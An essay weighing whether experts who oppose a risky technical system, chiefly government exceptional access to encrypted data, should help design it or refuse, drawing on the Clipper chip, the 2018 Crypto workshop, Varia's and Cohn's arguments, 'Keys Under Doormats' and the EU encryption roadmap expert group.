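# Whether critics of a risky technical system should help design it or refuse

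## What critics of a technical system choose between

Governments and companies sometimes propose technical systems that experts in the field consider dangerous or wrong. These critics can choose engagement, which means contributing to the design in the hope of making the result safer, or withdrawal, which means declining to contribute. Those who engage may do so as authors, builders, advisers, committee members or employees. The choice is an ethical one, but it depends partly on facts, such as whether the system will go ahead without the critic. Critics have faced it over missile defence, internet standards, contact-tracing apps and artificial intelligence, and they continue to face it over encryption.

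Crypto 2018, a leading conference for researchers who design and break ciphers, hosted a one-day workshop on encryption and surveillance in Santa Barbara, California, on 19 August 2018. Some researchers presented designs that would let governments read encrypted data, while others urged their colleagues not to work on such designs at all.

### Keys, access and the Clipper chip

A protocol is a set of rules for exchanging data between computers, specifying which machine sends what, in what order, and in what form. People also use the word for the published design of such a system. Protocols for private communication depend on keys. A key is a secret number that a program uses to scramble readable text, and nobody can unscramble it without that number or a matching one. Long keys are hard to guess because there are so many possibilities. An 80-bit key is one of 2^80 possible numbers, which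 is roughly a 1 followed by 24 zeros.

With end-to-end encryption, only the communicating parties hold the keys, so the service that carries a message cannot read it or give police a readable copy, even if they have a warrant. Exceptional access is a built-in means for a government to read encrypted data under legal authority; opponents usually call it a backdoor. Mayank Varia explains in *A Roadmap for Exceptional Access Research* (2018) that exceptional access is harder to define than end-to-end encryption. End-to-end encryption separates people who have the key from everyone else, while exceptional access must sometimes let in one party out of the billions who lack the key. Access does not have to involve breaking the cipher. In *Resisting Law Enforcement's Siren Song* (2018), Cindy Cohn recounts and rejects a scheme described by British officials, in which the service would silently add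 an official to a conversation as an extra participant.

The best-known early fight was over the Clipper chip, which the Clinton White House announced in 1993 for use in secure telephones. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had designed the chip's cipher in secret. At the start of each call, the phone sent a copy of that call's key, encrypted under a key that the government knew, so a wiretapper only had to decrypt the copy. Matt Blaze describes this arrangement, called key escrow, in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*. In 1994 he found that users could forge the part of the transmission that carried the copy, and so keep the encryption while shutting the government out. The proposal was dead by 1996, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. Accounts differ on why it failed. The think tank New America calls Blaze's discovery the final blow. Monteiro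 (2026), in *Security Is Not Enough*, puts more weight on industry, which expected foreign customers to reject a product that the US government could decrypt, and adds that nobody ever found a flaw that exposed users' data.

### The workshop in Santa Barbara

The dispute revived in late 2014, when Apple, Google and WhatsApp announced stronger encryption by default and the director of the FBI complained that investigators with lawful authority could not always get the evidence. Three academics chaired the 2018 workshop: Tim Edgar of Brown University, Joan Feigenbaum of Yale and Daniel Weitzner of MIT. In *Perspectives on Encryption and Surveillance*, Weitzner (2018) says they wanted participants to wrestle with the "real and sometimes inconvenient" technical and policy factors. Officials also attended, including Adam Ingle of Australia's Department of Home Affairs and Ian Levy of the British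 signals-intelligence agency GCHQ. Both appeared with Cohn, then EFF's executive director, on a panel that Lawfare, a site on law and national security, later released as a podcast.

Matt Tait, Stefan Savage, Ernie Brickell and Varia presented access designs, according to *CRYPTO 2018*, Riana Pfefferkorn's first-hand account of the day for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Savage, of the University of California San Diego, wanted police to be able to open phones one at a time but never in bulk. In Monteiro's summary, the unlocking key stays on the phone, so nobody has to guard millions of keys in one place. Police must physically hold the phone for a set period before the mechanism will work. The manufacturer must then cooperate, and the phone displays a notice that someone has tried to unlock it. The manufacturer still holds a secret worth stealing, and much of the criticism of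 the scheme has focused on this.

Varia and his co-author Charles Wright relied on expense instead. Their scheme builds a puzzle into each message's key. Anybody with enough money could solve it, but they would have to spend hundreds of millions to billions of dollars upfront, then between a thousand and a million dollars for each break. Only a state could afford the upfront cost, and even a state would have to choose its targets. So both designs are meant to guard against mass surveillance. According to Weitzner, the presenters also said clearly that their systems were far from ready for public use.

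Cohn stayed for these talks and objected to the whole exercise. In Pfefferkorn's paraphrase, she asked why cryptographers were letting the government manipulate them into solving its problem when their job was to strengthen computer security. Pfefferkorn was glad to see the designs presented to an audience that could find the holes in them, including Ron Rivest, the "R" in the RSA cipher. She thought it better to test such ideas than to leave them unvoiced. But she feared that officials would use the mere existence of the designs as evidence that experts disagreed after all.

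### From co-author to boycott

Savage and Varia engaged as fully as a critic can, by writing designs. Advising is a more limited form of engagement. In the 1990s the US government had outside experts audit Clipper's secret cipher, and their report supported the claims that it was secure, though some opponents complained that the reviewers were too close to the NSA. In 2021 Apple planned to scan photos on its customers' devices for child sexual abuse material, and published favourable assessments by three outside academics. Advisers like these may never have been critics, but a critic who accepts the role also lends the project a respected name. This is called legitimation, the support that an expert's participation gives a project whatever the expert intends.

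Outside criticism means analysing a design and publishing its faults without helping to build it. Blaze did this to Clipper, and Eran Tromer did it in 2018 to a scheme by Ray Ozzie, a former Microsoft executive. Under Ozzie's scheme, police would take an encrypted key off a seized phone, send it to the manufacturer and get back a code to unlock the phone. Tromer noticed that nothing checked whether the key on the screen belonged to the phone that police had seized. A thief with a stolen phone could therefore let police seize a doctored handset that displayed the stolen phone's encrypted key. The police would obtain the unlocking code and type it into the handset, which would deliver it to the thief. Savage, whose own design has a similar core, then sketched some ways to block the attack. Outside critics lend no name to a system and remain free to say that the whole project should stop, but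 their work is hard to count as non-participation, because the flaws they publish can help designers improve the system.

The weakest form of withdrawal is silent abstention, where a researcher works on something else without saying why. Outsiders can't distinguish this from lack of interest. Pfefferkorn saw something close to it at the workshop, where cryptographers murmured their doubts to one another during the talks, and she asked them afterwards to write those doubts up. An announced refusal adds a public reason, which other people can weigh or copy. Resignation is open only to someone who has already worked on the project, so the person who resigns speaks with knowledge of it but gives up any further say in it.

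A boycott is a collective refusal meant to deprive a project of something it needs. Widespread opposition alone is not a boycott. Monteiro reports that more than 50,000 people signed a petition against the Clipper chip, but they were not withholding labour needed for its cipher, which the NSA had already designed.

In practice critics often occupy more than one of these positions. Feigenbaum co-chaired a workshop that featured many access designs, and in a 2019 column in *Communications of the ACM* she opposed mandating access now but argued that the subject deserved more study. Critics can also ask to take part in a process they think should not go ahead. The European Commission is preparing a "Technology Roadmap" to identify ways for police to read encrypted data lawfully, with help from an expert group and conclusions due in 2026. *Technical experts call on Commissioner Virkkunen for a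 seat on the table* (2025), from the digital-rights network EDRi, presents an open letter from 39 organisations and 43 experts as a request for meaningful participation in that work. EFF, describing what appears to be the same letter, presents it as a call for the Commission to change course, and says that no technical form of lawful access to end-to-end encrypted messages preserves security and privacy.

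### Unworkable, or wrong even if it worked

Critics who decline to work on exceptional access usually give the technical reason that nobody can build a door that only the police can use. Pfefferkorn reports this as the general view of the field after a quarter-century of research, and the influential 2015 report "Keys Under Doormats" argues it in detail. CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency response team, repeats a colleague's description of the Commission's plan as a roadmap to "a square that is also round".

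Feigenbaum doubts that anyone has established such a strong claim. She points out that police forces have never specified precisely what they need, and that cryptographers can sometimes achieve a weaker but still useful version of a goal they can't achieve in its general form. If she is right, a critic whose only objection is technical can object only until someone builds a version that works.

Josh Benaloh (2018), a cryptographer at Microsoft Research, raises a different kind of objection in *What if Responsible Encryption Back-Doors Were Possible?*, an essay for a series that followed the workshop. He asks readers to suppose that someone has built a system that admits authorised officials without undue risk of admitting anyone else, and he still rejects it. He argues that a warrant gives police the right to search but doesn't guarantee that they will find anything. Curtain makers, for example,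 don't have to make curtains that turn transparent for the authorities. He also argues that a company selling encryption acts as its customer's agent, much as a lawyer does, and that compulsory access would cast doubt on the loyalty of every such agent. His final concern is that a government could watch many people once watching one takes few resources.

People so often confuse the two objections that John Levine, who posted the essay to a cryptography mailing list, asked readers not to "waste everyone's time by replying 'but they're not!'" A pseudonymous subscriber who had attended every session of the workshop, hbaker1 (2018), replied with a third objection, that the event was a setup, but this was a guess about other people's motives. Another subscriber answered that opponents of backdoors refuse to engage with the other side's arguments.

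Monteiro offers a way to tell which objection a critic holds, using a hypothetical law that requires access on Savage's model and also forbids police to buy hacking tools. Police money now supports a market in which firms profit from keeping flaws in phones secret, so closing that market might make phones safer overall, despite the risk the access mechanism adds. Nobody knows whether it would, but a critic who cares only about security would have to welcome the law if it did. Anyone who would still object has some other reason. Monteiro finds one in the response to Apple's scanning plan. Veteran opponents of exceptional access objected to searching everyone's private data without suspicion, and wrote that this "crosses a red line". They did not claim that scanning on the phone was less secure than the existing practice of scanning on company servers, though Monteiro concedes that a full comparison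 would have to count the new openings for attackers.

"Wrong even if it worked" combines two claims, though. One is a forecast, such as Benaloh's point about cheap surveillance. Philip Zimmermann, who wrote the email encryption program PGP, made another forecast to the US Senate in 1996. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* quotes his warning that very bad people sometimes win elections, and that the wrong infrastructure would let them watch every move of their opponents. The other claim is that searching someone without suspicion wrongs that person, whatever comes of it. Evidence about how governments behave bears on the forecasts but has little bearing on this second claim.

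A critic who thinks that access cannot work safely has good reason to examine designs and even to try building one, since failure would prove the point. For a critic who thinks access is wrong in any form, a better design may be worse, because legislators are more likely to adopt it. But this critic could still consistently help with the design if they expect the system to be built anyway and want to make it less harmful.

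### Where the two sides part

The remaining dispute is mostly about the effects of taking part. Monteiro notes that researchers who design access systems have tended to regard surveillance as inevitable. If they are right, a critic who refuses loses all influence over the system without protecting the public from it. Much then depends on replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same work if a given person declined.

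Even if the system will be built anyway, it is uncertain whether critics can change it by helping. Savage can specify a waiting period in a paper, but he cannot make a government or a manufacturer keep it. Pfefferkorn observed that once the presenters had released their work, they had little control over its use.

Helping with the design may also make the system more likely to be adopted. Critics had some basis for this fear, since the US Attorney General cited Ozzie's proposal in a 2019 speech supporting law enforcement access to encrypted data. It is much harder to show whether such citations influence legislation.

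Critics also have to judge whether refusing would stop the system, which is a separate question from whether any one of them can be replaced. One cryptographer may be replaceable even if the profession as a whole is not, so a refusal that would be futile alone might work if enough others joined it. Clipper failed amid loud opposition, but the rival accounts of its end seem to leave open how much the experts contributed.

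The last question, whether taking part is wrong in itself, would remain even if all the others were answered. Some refusers hold that it is, because it makes the helper complicit, meaning morally responsible for contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. Their opponents reply that this puts the refuser's clean conscience ahead of the interests of the people who will have to live with the system.

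## The case for working on the system one fears

Critics who help to design a system they fear usually rely on an argument with four premises:

1. Someone may well build the system whether or not its critics help.
2. The critics understand its dangers better than the people who would otherwise design it.
3. Their work would change the design.
4. The improvement would outweigh whatever their help adds to the project.

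Even someone who opposes any police access to encrypted phones can accept all four, because if an access mechanism is introduced anyway, they might still want it to work on only one phone at a time.

The less likely a system is to be built without its critics, the more they need to improve the design to justify helping. If a government is certain to build it anyway, their help can't make it more likely, so even a small improvement is a gain. If the project needs the critics, helping could do more harm than good, even with the same improvement. Suppose their work reduces the damage the system would do by 20% but makes adoption 50% more likely. The expected damage then rises by 20%, because 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. Whether safer designs speed adoption is a disputed question of fact.

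The premises are also in some tension. A government determined to go ahead without its critics may be unwilling to take their advice. The argument works best when the builder doesn't need the critics but would still listen to them.

Governments keep trying to get access. TechRadar's *Digital rights advocates urge EU to step in and save encryption* reports that opponents of a current Canadian bill, C-22, warn it would let a minister secretly order companies to weaken their products' security. The Canadian Senate could finish studying the bill as early as October 2026. But a bill is not yet a working system, and the Clipper chip failed despite White House support.

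### Varia's argument from worse methods

Mayank Varia's 2018 roadmap is the fullest example of this reasoning. Varia, a computer scientist then at Boston University, thinks deploying any existing design for exceptional access would put the whole digital ecosystem at risk. He still wants researchers to work on the problem, because governments don't wait for good designs before they act.

By Varia's count, more than half of the world's population lives in countries whose laws already require that someone be able to recover encrypted content. He thinks the systems in use there allow more surveillance, with less accountability, than a properly designed access system might. Elsewhere the main alternative is lawful hacking, in which police exploit a flaw in a suspect's phone or software to get around the encryption. Everyone else's copy of the product has the same flaw, and a government that relies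 on it has a reason not to tell the manufacturer. Varia adds that work done now might prevent a hasty and badly planned law later.

Research on access had been mostly dormant for two decades. Those who favor working on a system they fear argue that researchers who stayed away did nothing to stop surveillance and left governments with crude tools.

The argument is weakest in assuming that governments would trade their crude tools for better ones. A state that can already read whatever it likes has little reason to adopt a system that makes it pay for each message, and Varia gives no example of one that has done so. Police who gained an access mechanism might also keep hacking, which is why Monteiro's hypothetical law had to forbid them to buy hacking tools. The argument is stronger for countries that have not yet chosen a method, where a good design could still displace a bad one.

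### What Varia would require of a design

Cryptographers like to define what a system must do before they build it. A definition outlasts any one design and gives everyone the same standard for testing designs. Varia complains that decades of argument have not produced even a rough consensus on how to define exceptional access, so he proposes a list of security properties.

One is targeting, meaning that each request covers specific people and specific data, as a warrant does. Existing designs do fairly well here, because police have to know exactly which device, file or message they want. Some warrants instead describe data by its content, and Varia suggests that these would need techniques for searching encrypted data.

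Accountability means that people can check that the government used its access only under lawful process. The check can come after a delay and need not reveal the full warrant or the decrypted data. Some existing designs let the person under investigation do the checking, some leave it to an auditor, and some publish enough for anyone to do it.

Federation means that several parties, ideally in different institutions, must approve each decryption, so that one corrupt official cannot act alone. It also rules out a master key that opens everything. Designers can enforce federation with secret sharing, which splits a key into pieces that are useless separately. In the simplest version, one agency holds a random number and another holds the key with that number added to it, using arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. Neither agency can learn anything about the key from its own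 number alone, but together they can subtract the random number to recover the key. Federation only helps if each party checks what it is approving. Varia cautions that technology companies have had trouble telling whether a request came from a real police officer with a court's permission.

Varia also wants to limit access so that a government can recover only a little data from a few people, and so that work on one request doesn't help with the next. The puzzles in his scheme with Charles Wright are meant to enforce this by making a state pay again for every message. The tightness of the limit depends on the price. At a thousand dollars a message, the bottom of their range, a state could read a million messages for a billion dollars on top of the upfront cost, while at a million dollars a message it could read only a thousand for the same money. A rich state might well pay the lower price,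 so setting the price is as much a political decision as a technical one.

The list also requires that only governments get access, that the design be public, and that the system not depend on any single safeguard. Varia doesn't claim that any existing design meets all these requirements, but he hopes designers can combine several partial solutions. He also concedes that other countries would copy the system, including some that care less about their citizens' safety and democratic values, and that this danger has no technical remedy.

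### What police would get

Varia then asks what access should provide, and here he wants governments to make choices. He sets out the options from easier to harder:

| Choice | Easier to build safely | Harder |
|---|---|---|
| Where the data is | Stored on a device or in the cloud | Also in transit between people |
| Where police must be | Holding the device | Anywhere |
| Which products | Encryption that is on by default | Every provider, including third-party apps |
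| Which period | Only after the government takes an interest in someone | Earlier data as well |
| Who can ask | One central office | Every police officer directly |
| Advance checking | None | Government can confirm that data follows the scheme before trying to decrypt it |
| Speed | Several days | Almost immediately |

He warns officials to treat these as trade-offs, not as a wishlist. Somebody might even prove that no system can meet the most demanding combinations of goals. But he thinks a system might be possible very soon if police wanted only the files of victims who had consented beforehand, or if they wanted data stored on a phone and could wait as long as a software update takes. He wants researchers to start with the easier settings and work up to the harder ones.

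These choices are the best reason to believe critics could improve a design. A system that unlocks a seized phone after several days is much less dangerous than one that reads anybody's messages live. Legislators without technical advice might ask for live access because nobody told them it was harder to make safe.

But governments have to supply some of the facts, and Varia and Feigenbaum both complain that they haven't. US agencies have offered only totals and individual stories about the cases in which encryption stops them. Without the missing facts, researchers can't tell whether the modest version would help police much. If it wouldn't, officials may soon ask for more.

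### A ban before the research

Before researchers start work, Varia wants Congress to prohibit the federal government from requiring companies to deploy access mechanisms. Officials had repeatedly threatened to seek such a requirement, even though researchers said it was premature. According to Varia, these threats scare off the scientists whose help officials say they want, because the scientists fear the government will impose "half-baked" early designs on everyone. He therefore thinks supporters of access should back the ban too, at least in the short term.

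During the ban, researchers could build prototypes and run small pilot tests. Legislatures would lift it only if the designs met agreed definitions of security and function and society then decided to use them. Varia also wants public funding, concrete information from police about what they need, and a commitment not to deploy anything until scientists and engineers agree that it is safe. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, had said that a country able to put a man on the moon could surely solve this problem. Varia replies that the government gave the moon programme a clear objective, time and money, and has given access research none of these.

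This position is conditional engagement, in which critics help only while certain conditions hold. A critic who applied Varia's condition strictly would refuse to work on access in any country where a mandate was likely, and so could act just as a boycotter would. Varia did not apply it that strictly, since he and Wright had already published their scheme when he called for the ban.

The protection is also limited. A legislature can repeal its own moratorium, and by then the designs will be public. An American ban would not bind the countries that already require access, and they could adopt whatever American researchers had published. Critics who quit cannot take back the help they have already given, so a condition protects them best if the government has to meet it before the work begins.

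Other critics have set different terms. In September 2017 the digital-rights group Access Now held a closed meeting in Washington for technologists, campaigners, company representatives and former officials. According to Access Now's *Encryption in the U.S.* (2018), the organisers asked everyone to assume, whatever their own position, that the law required an access mechanism for encrypted devices. The participants accepted this requirement, which Varia wanted Congress to rule out, only for the sake of argument and within agreed limits. Officials would have to act in good faith, respect current legal standards and follow clear rules on handling data. The law would not dictate a particular mechanism. The mechanism would cover encryption on devices but not messaging services, and would be tied to the cellular network.

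Nobody at the meeting had to design anything. The participants used the exercise largely to work out what harm a mandate would do, and concluded, among other things, that it would burden poor and marginalised communities most. They also broadly agreed that police should need at least a warrant based on probable cause, and several wanted to rule out remote use. Such an exercise lets critics influence the limits on a future system without supplying a design for it, though officials can still cite it as evidence that the critics were willing to discuss terms.

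A critic who joins an official committee also needs the freedom to disagree on the record, to leave, and to say why. Without it, officials can advertise the critic's name while keeping the critic's objections private.

### A duty to the people exposed

Another argument for engagement, based on professional duty, depends less on forecasts. People who use a phone cannot inspect its encryption, so they rely on the few who can. On this view, an expert who sees a flaw has a duty to the people exposed to it to correct it. An engineer who notices a weak beam in the plans for a bridge should correct it for the people who will drive across, even if she thinks the town should never have approved the bridge.

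Security professionals already accept something like this. When they find a flaw in a product, they normally tell the manufacturer so that it can fix the flaw quickly and thoroughly, a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Otmar Lendl, writing for the Austrian emergency response team CERT.at, notes in *A review of the “Concluding report of the High-Level Group”* (2025) that an EU directive, NIS2, requires such teams to work this way. He calls leaving flaws open for police use "completely anathema" to his profession.

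However, critics can fulfill a duty to report flaws without joining the design team. Matt Blaze warned the public about Clipper without helping the NSA, and Eran Tromer found the hole in Ray Ozzie's scheme without becoming its co-author. If outside criticism can do this much, critics seem to have no professional duty to help with the design.

The best reply is that outsiders often see a design only after its designers have settled the big questions, when it is much easier to patch a detail than to change the plan. European scientists have spent years responding to a separate EU bill, on detecting child sexual abuse material in private messages. The Commission proposed it in May 2022. TechRadar's *Chat Control* reports that more than 600 experts have signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning, the fifth such letter since July 2023. They argue that the detection software is easy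 to evade and could lead to accusations against innocent people, and that inspecting messages before encryption defeats the purpose of encrypting them. The Internet Watch Foundation, a child safety organisation, disputes the technical criticism. The series of letters began more than a year after the bill appeared, and negotiators were still arguing over what it should cover.

Still, the European Parliament wants detection only for suspects whom a judicial authority has identified, which is the position the scientists support. It isn't clear how much the letters had to do with that, but it would be wrong to conclude that they failed, since outside critics can evidently find allies among legislators.

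Another reply is that finding a fault doesn't tell anyone how to avoid it. After Tromer published his attack, somebody still had to work out how to block it, and Stefan Savage's sketches were a contribution to design. Critics who think a safe system is possible may feel they owe the public a fix as well. Those who think it impossible have no fix to offer, so their duty is only to explain why.

So critics can fulfil the duty from outside if the designers publish early and answer objections. If the work is secret or will be hard to reverse, the duty gives critics a reason to get involved sooner, provided somebody will listen to them. Cindy Cohn starts from a similar idea of the cryptographer's job and reaches the opposite conclusion.

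### Who joined the European roadmap, and on what terms

European cryptographers have faced this choice since April 2025, when the European Commission announced its Technology Roadmap on encryption. Two open letters followed in May. In *Joint Letter European Internal Security Strategy* (2025), published by the Center for Democracy and Technology, civil society groups, companies and security experts raised urgent concerns about how the plan might affect end-to-end encryption.

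The other letter is the request for seats described earlier. EDRi's *Academics, technologists and other experts call for a key role* (2025) gives its full text. The signatories include prominent cryptographers such as Bart Preneel of Leuven, Tanja Lange of Eindhoven and Kenneth Paterson of ETH Zurich. They cite a wide scientific consensus that safe access is impossible, but still ask for a meeting with the commissioner, offer technical briefings, and request places for academics, independent technologists, lawyers and civil society.

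Preneel gave his reasons in a Help Net Security interview, *Why EU encryption policy needs technical and civil society input*. He thinks a warrant for encrypted data is much harder to keep proportionate than a warrant to search a house. Interception now reveals far more about each person and captures data about more bystanders. It is also easier to extend across borders and has become so cheap that police are likely to seek many more warrants. Any access mechanism also adds an interface that organised criminals and foreign intelligence services will want to attack. But Preneel accepts that police have lost some of their traditional methods. He also worries that some police teams concentrate on solving crimes without fully understanding the wider effects on security and privacy. He wants independent experts present to help work out, case by case, what is technically possible.

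A critic can have good reason to ask to join a group whose stated aim they believe is impossible. If the group's job includes finding out what can't be done, it needs members who will say so.

The European Commission set the group's terms in June 2025. Its *Informal Commission Expert Group for a Technology Roadmap on Encryption* limits the group to 15 members. Up to 12 are unpaid individuals who must act independently and in the public interest. The others represent Europol, the EU's cybersecurity agency and its data protection supervisor. Two Commission departments appoint the members and chair the meetings. RIPE's *European Commission informal Expert Group for a Technology Roadmap on Encryption*, a message to a mailing list for network engineers, shared the call for applicants and called it "an important one" because the group would advise on new laws. According to the Council of the EU's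 *Access to data for effective law enforcement* (2026), the group first met in December 2025 with 15 members, and governments expected results by the end of 2026.

Lendl had joined the group by February 2026. In CERT.at's *Encryption vs. Lawful Interception* (2025), he had asked why people who enjoy complaining about EU policy didn't get involved and try to improve it.

He joined without having seen a design that worked. In his October 2025 review, he described asking at Europol's cybercrime centre how police could have access without weakening security. He was told, in effect, that there must be a way, that he should be more creative, and that somebody had once claimed to have a solution. In CERT.at's *Lawful access to encrypted data* (2026), his first article as a member, he concluded that any simple access solution would have significant downsides. He worried most about how far the damage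 from one mistake could spread. A wrongful tap on an old telephone line harmed the people on that line, but a leaked key for an interface built into phones could expose millions of devices at once.

Lendl set out his limits six days later, in the second part of CERT.at's *Lawful access to encrypted data* (2026). He rules out weakened encryption algorithms and any system that a single breach could destroy. He wants technical as well as legal restrictions on who may use the system, since an emergency, a change of government or corruption could override the legal ones. For example, police might have to physically hold a device before they can start a wiretap. He also wants an audit trail that nobody can alter. Finally, he asks whether the regulators and companies involved would agree to compensate people harmed by their failures, and suggests that if nobody would, society has not finished assessing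 the risk.

These demands are close to Varia's. Both men reject a master key and want technical limits on use and a reliable record of it. They wrote their lists more than seven years apart, so the similarity suggests that experts can describe a tolerable system fairly consistently. Their agreement does little to show whether anyone can build one, and Lendl wrote in October that he had seen no proposal that reconciled access with security.

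He also wanted both sides to agree on the tests before anyone looked for a design. His draft questions include whether a scheme works for open-source software, whether it weakens the security of people who are not targets, and whether it makes people distrust automatic updates. The last question matters because police might deliver spyware to a suspect through an update, and some law-abiding users would then switch updates off and leave their devices open to ordinary attacks. Writing such tests is a way of engaging that can rule designs out as well as improve them.

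The Commission's terms meet some of the conditions that critics have set. An earlier High-Level Group, whose report led to the roadmap, met behind closed doors. Euronews (2024) reported EDRi's complaints that the group was missing from the public register of expert groups and that campaigners had to request its minutes each time. The new group must appear on that register, and the Commission must publish its agendas and minutes, with some exceptions. Members who vote against a recommendation or abstain can have a summary of their reasons attached to it, and they can also resign. But members have a duty of professional secrecy and can deliberate in public only if the Commission departments agree. Lendl's articles show that members can at least discuss the problem in general terms.

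The new group's members are working without the main assurance that Varia thought researchers needed. Inside Privacy's *European Commission publishes its plan to enable more effective law enforcement access* notes that the Commission had not indicated that it would propose a law requiring companies to break encryption, but this is much weaker than a ban on such laws. The High-Level Group had recommended research into whether "built-in lawful access obligations" were technically feasible, and one of the new group's tasks is to help the Commission prepare policy on access.

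The terms repeatedly require that access must not undermine cybersecurity, and a member who takes this literally could reject every option. But where no suitable tool exists, they also call for recommendations on how to develop one, with specific steps and a timeline. By contrast, Lendl, a mathematician by training, wrote in his October review that one should first ask whether a solution exists, and that legislators should start writing laws only if it does. If he or another member decides that no solution exists and the majority disagrees, the terms allow that member to put the reasons in an annex.

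## The case for refusing to help

A member of the European expert group who thinks safe access is impossible can vote against a recommendation and attach the reasons. Cindy Cohn wants cryptographers to turn down the work in the first place. Her 2018 essay says the American, British and Australian governments had changed tactics and begun to praise strong encryption while encouraging researchers to find ways to reach the data without altering the encryption itself. A company might add a hidden listener to a conversation, for example, or send a suspect's phone a compromised update. Cohn thinks governments need only a few respected experts to produce such schemes, and she gives four reasons for experts to refuse.

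### Cohn's four reasons

Her practical reason is that time is short. Few leading researchers tackle security problems broadly, and the problems are multiplying. Attackers had already hit hospitals, retailers and the personnel files of the US government. Researchers who work on making an access mechanism slightly less dangerous have less time to protect people from such attacks.

This argument should persuade researchers who would otherwise be fixing those problems, but many would be doing something else. Rogaway (2015), in *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work*, complains that most academic cryptographers treat their field as a fun and politically neutral game, remote from real-world concerns. If he is right, a month spent on access research may only replace a month spent on a puzzle. The argument would also be much weaker if a good design were within reach. Mayank Varia hopes that careful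 access research will reduce surveillance, and if it did, the research would protect users.

Cohn also argues that nobody can build access that admits well-meaning officials and keeps everyone else out. The NSA had lost control of its own hacking tools several times in a few years, so she rejects the old official idea that "nobody but us" could exploit a weakness. If companies held the keys, attackers would target the companies instead. The companies would also have to judge hundreds of thousands of official requests a year and get each one right. And if a company can open messages for the United States, then China, Egypt, Turkey and Saudi Arabia will demand the same access. The company must then decide which governments deserve it, or help all of them.

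A good enough design could protect against thieves. In Stefan Savage's scheme, police must hold a phone for days before they can open it, so the manufacturer's secret is much less useful to someone who steals it from the other side of the world. But no design could prevent abuse by other governments, because no mechanism can verify that the court behind a warrant is fair. Varia's puzzles keep out people who lack hundreds of millions of dollars, and plenty of repressive states have that much. Cohn concludes that nobody should build a worldwide means of breaking into private communications until countries agree on when governments may use it, an agreement that cryptographers can't supply.

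Another of her reasons is the fear, later shared by Otmar Lendl, that people will stop trusting software updates if one might carry a government's eavesdropping tool. She also expects governments to use gag orders to keep such tools secret. Criminals might then discover a tool and use it while the order stopped the company from warning anyone.

This worry counts heavily against hidden listeners and compromised updates. It counts much less against a scheme that works only on a phone in police possession and displays a notice to the owner, as Savage's does. Lendl joined the European group despite the same worry, so a critic can share it and still take part.

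Cohn's remaining reason is political. Police agencies had failed to overcome the opposition of security experts, and she thinks they now wanted to turn a question for legislatures into one for engineers. Once a few experts say that access is feasible, officials can tell legislators that experts are divided. When Ray Ozzie proposed his scheme, someone in law enforcement told *Wired* that they welcomed having a person of his experience present it. Cohn thinks that even well-engineered access would leave a policy question about how much risk the public should bear so that police can listen in.

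This reason for refusing would still apply if the design were good, and might even be stronger, since a convincing prototype is more useful at a legislative hearing than a clumsy one. But Cohn also relies on the expert consensus, saying that no serious security expert thinks anyone can build access at scale without putting everybody at risk. If experts avoid the subject partly to keep that consensus intact, legislators have less reason to treat it as evidence. They could fairly ask whether nobody has found a safe design because none exists, or because the people best able to find one declined to look. Refusers can reduce this problem by saying whether they doubt such a system can work or would refuse to build it even if it could.

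Even a good design would not resolve Cohn's worries about foreign governments and about who should decide. These are political questions, and cryptographers have no special authority to settle them. But cryptographers know things that legislators need to hear, and they can explain them without designing anything.

### Using expertise from outside

In 2015 the director of the FBI and the British prime minister were calling for access to encrypted data. That July, *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), a report by 15 computer scientists and security experts, examined what this would involve. Most of the 15 had written a similar report in 1997 about the proposals that followed the Clipper chip. Officials had still not said precisely what they wanted, so the group worked out likely requirements and applied them to two cases, a worldwide messaging app and a smartphone.

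"Keys Under Doormats" describes three general problems with giving police access to encrypted messages. The first is that it would reverse the best current practice, called forward secrecy, in which a messaging system encrypts messages with temporary keys and deletes the keys straight after use. A thief who later steals the server's key still can't read old messages, because the keys that would open them no longer exist. To give police those messages, somebody would have to keep the temporary keys. The recipient also uses the temporary key to check that nobody has forged the message, so anyone who kept a copy might be able to forge messages as well as read them.

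Access would also make systems more complicated, and every new feature can interact with the others in unforeseen ways. Hundreds of thousands of developers around the world would have to add and test this feature. Police would normally use it in secret, which would make testing harder.

The last problem is that whoever holds the credentials that open everyone's data becomes a target for attackers. Security engineers normally protect such valuable credentials by keeping them offline or splitting them among several people, but police say they need data quickly, which makes both impractical. "Keys Under Doormats" cites the US Office of Personnel Management, whose poor security had just caused numerous federal agencies to lose sensitive data.

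These problems affect some designs more than others. Forward secrecy protects messages in transit, so it matters little for a scheme that covers files stored on a phone. The danger of keeping keys in one place depends partly on how quickly police need access. If they could wait several days, each key could be split among several institutions. Complexity is harder to avoid, although a feature that a few phone manufacturers add is simpler to test than one that every app developer must add.

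Abelson and colleagues thought the greatest obstacle might be jurisdiction. They asked whether a British developer whose app had Chinese users would have to give the Chinese police access, and who would decide which countries respected the rule of law enough to take part. They also questioned the official case for access. In 1992 an FBI unit had warned that within three years no more than 40% of wiretaps would be intelligible, but they say police surveillance became much more effective instead.

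They did not object to lawful surveillance orders that respect human rights. They demanded concrete technical requirements that outsiders could examine, and advised legislators to reject any proposal without them. This leaves the design work to the government, so critics can keep making the demand for years without designing any part of an access system. But it also gives researchers like Savage and Varia a reason to produce something concrete. Daniel Weitzner, one of the 15 authors, later co-chaired the workshop where Savage and Varia presented their designs.

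It is hard to know how much such reports achieve. "Keys Under Doormats" says that its authors' 1997 findings helped policymakers decide against mandatory access, but it also attributes the end of the campaign for such access to industry pressure during the dotcom boom and political resistance from the European Union and others.

Phillip Rogaway, a cryptographer at the University of California, Davis, wants his colleagues to do more than criticise. He set out his argument in an essay accompanying a lecture he gave in Auckland in December 2015, two years after Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance. Rogaway regards the inability to protect ordinary people from such surveillance as a failure of his field, and calls for a community-wide effort to develop better means of resisting it. He thinks cryptography rearranges power because it affects who can do what with information, so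 cryptographers have a political effect even if they ignore politics and just solve puzzles.

One argument for refusal rests on an ethic of responsibility that professional bodies have promoted since the Second World War. Scientists and engineers change society, and public debate needs their perspective because outsiders find their work hard to understand. On this view, they should choose work that does good, or at least refuse work that does harm, and consider which organisations they work for. Some have acted on such views after joining a project, as the software engineer David Parnas did when he resigned from an American missile-defence panel in 1985.

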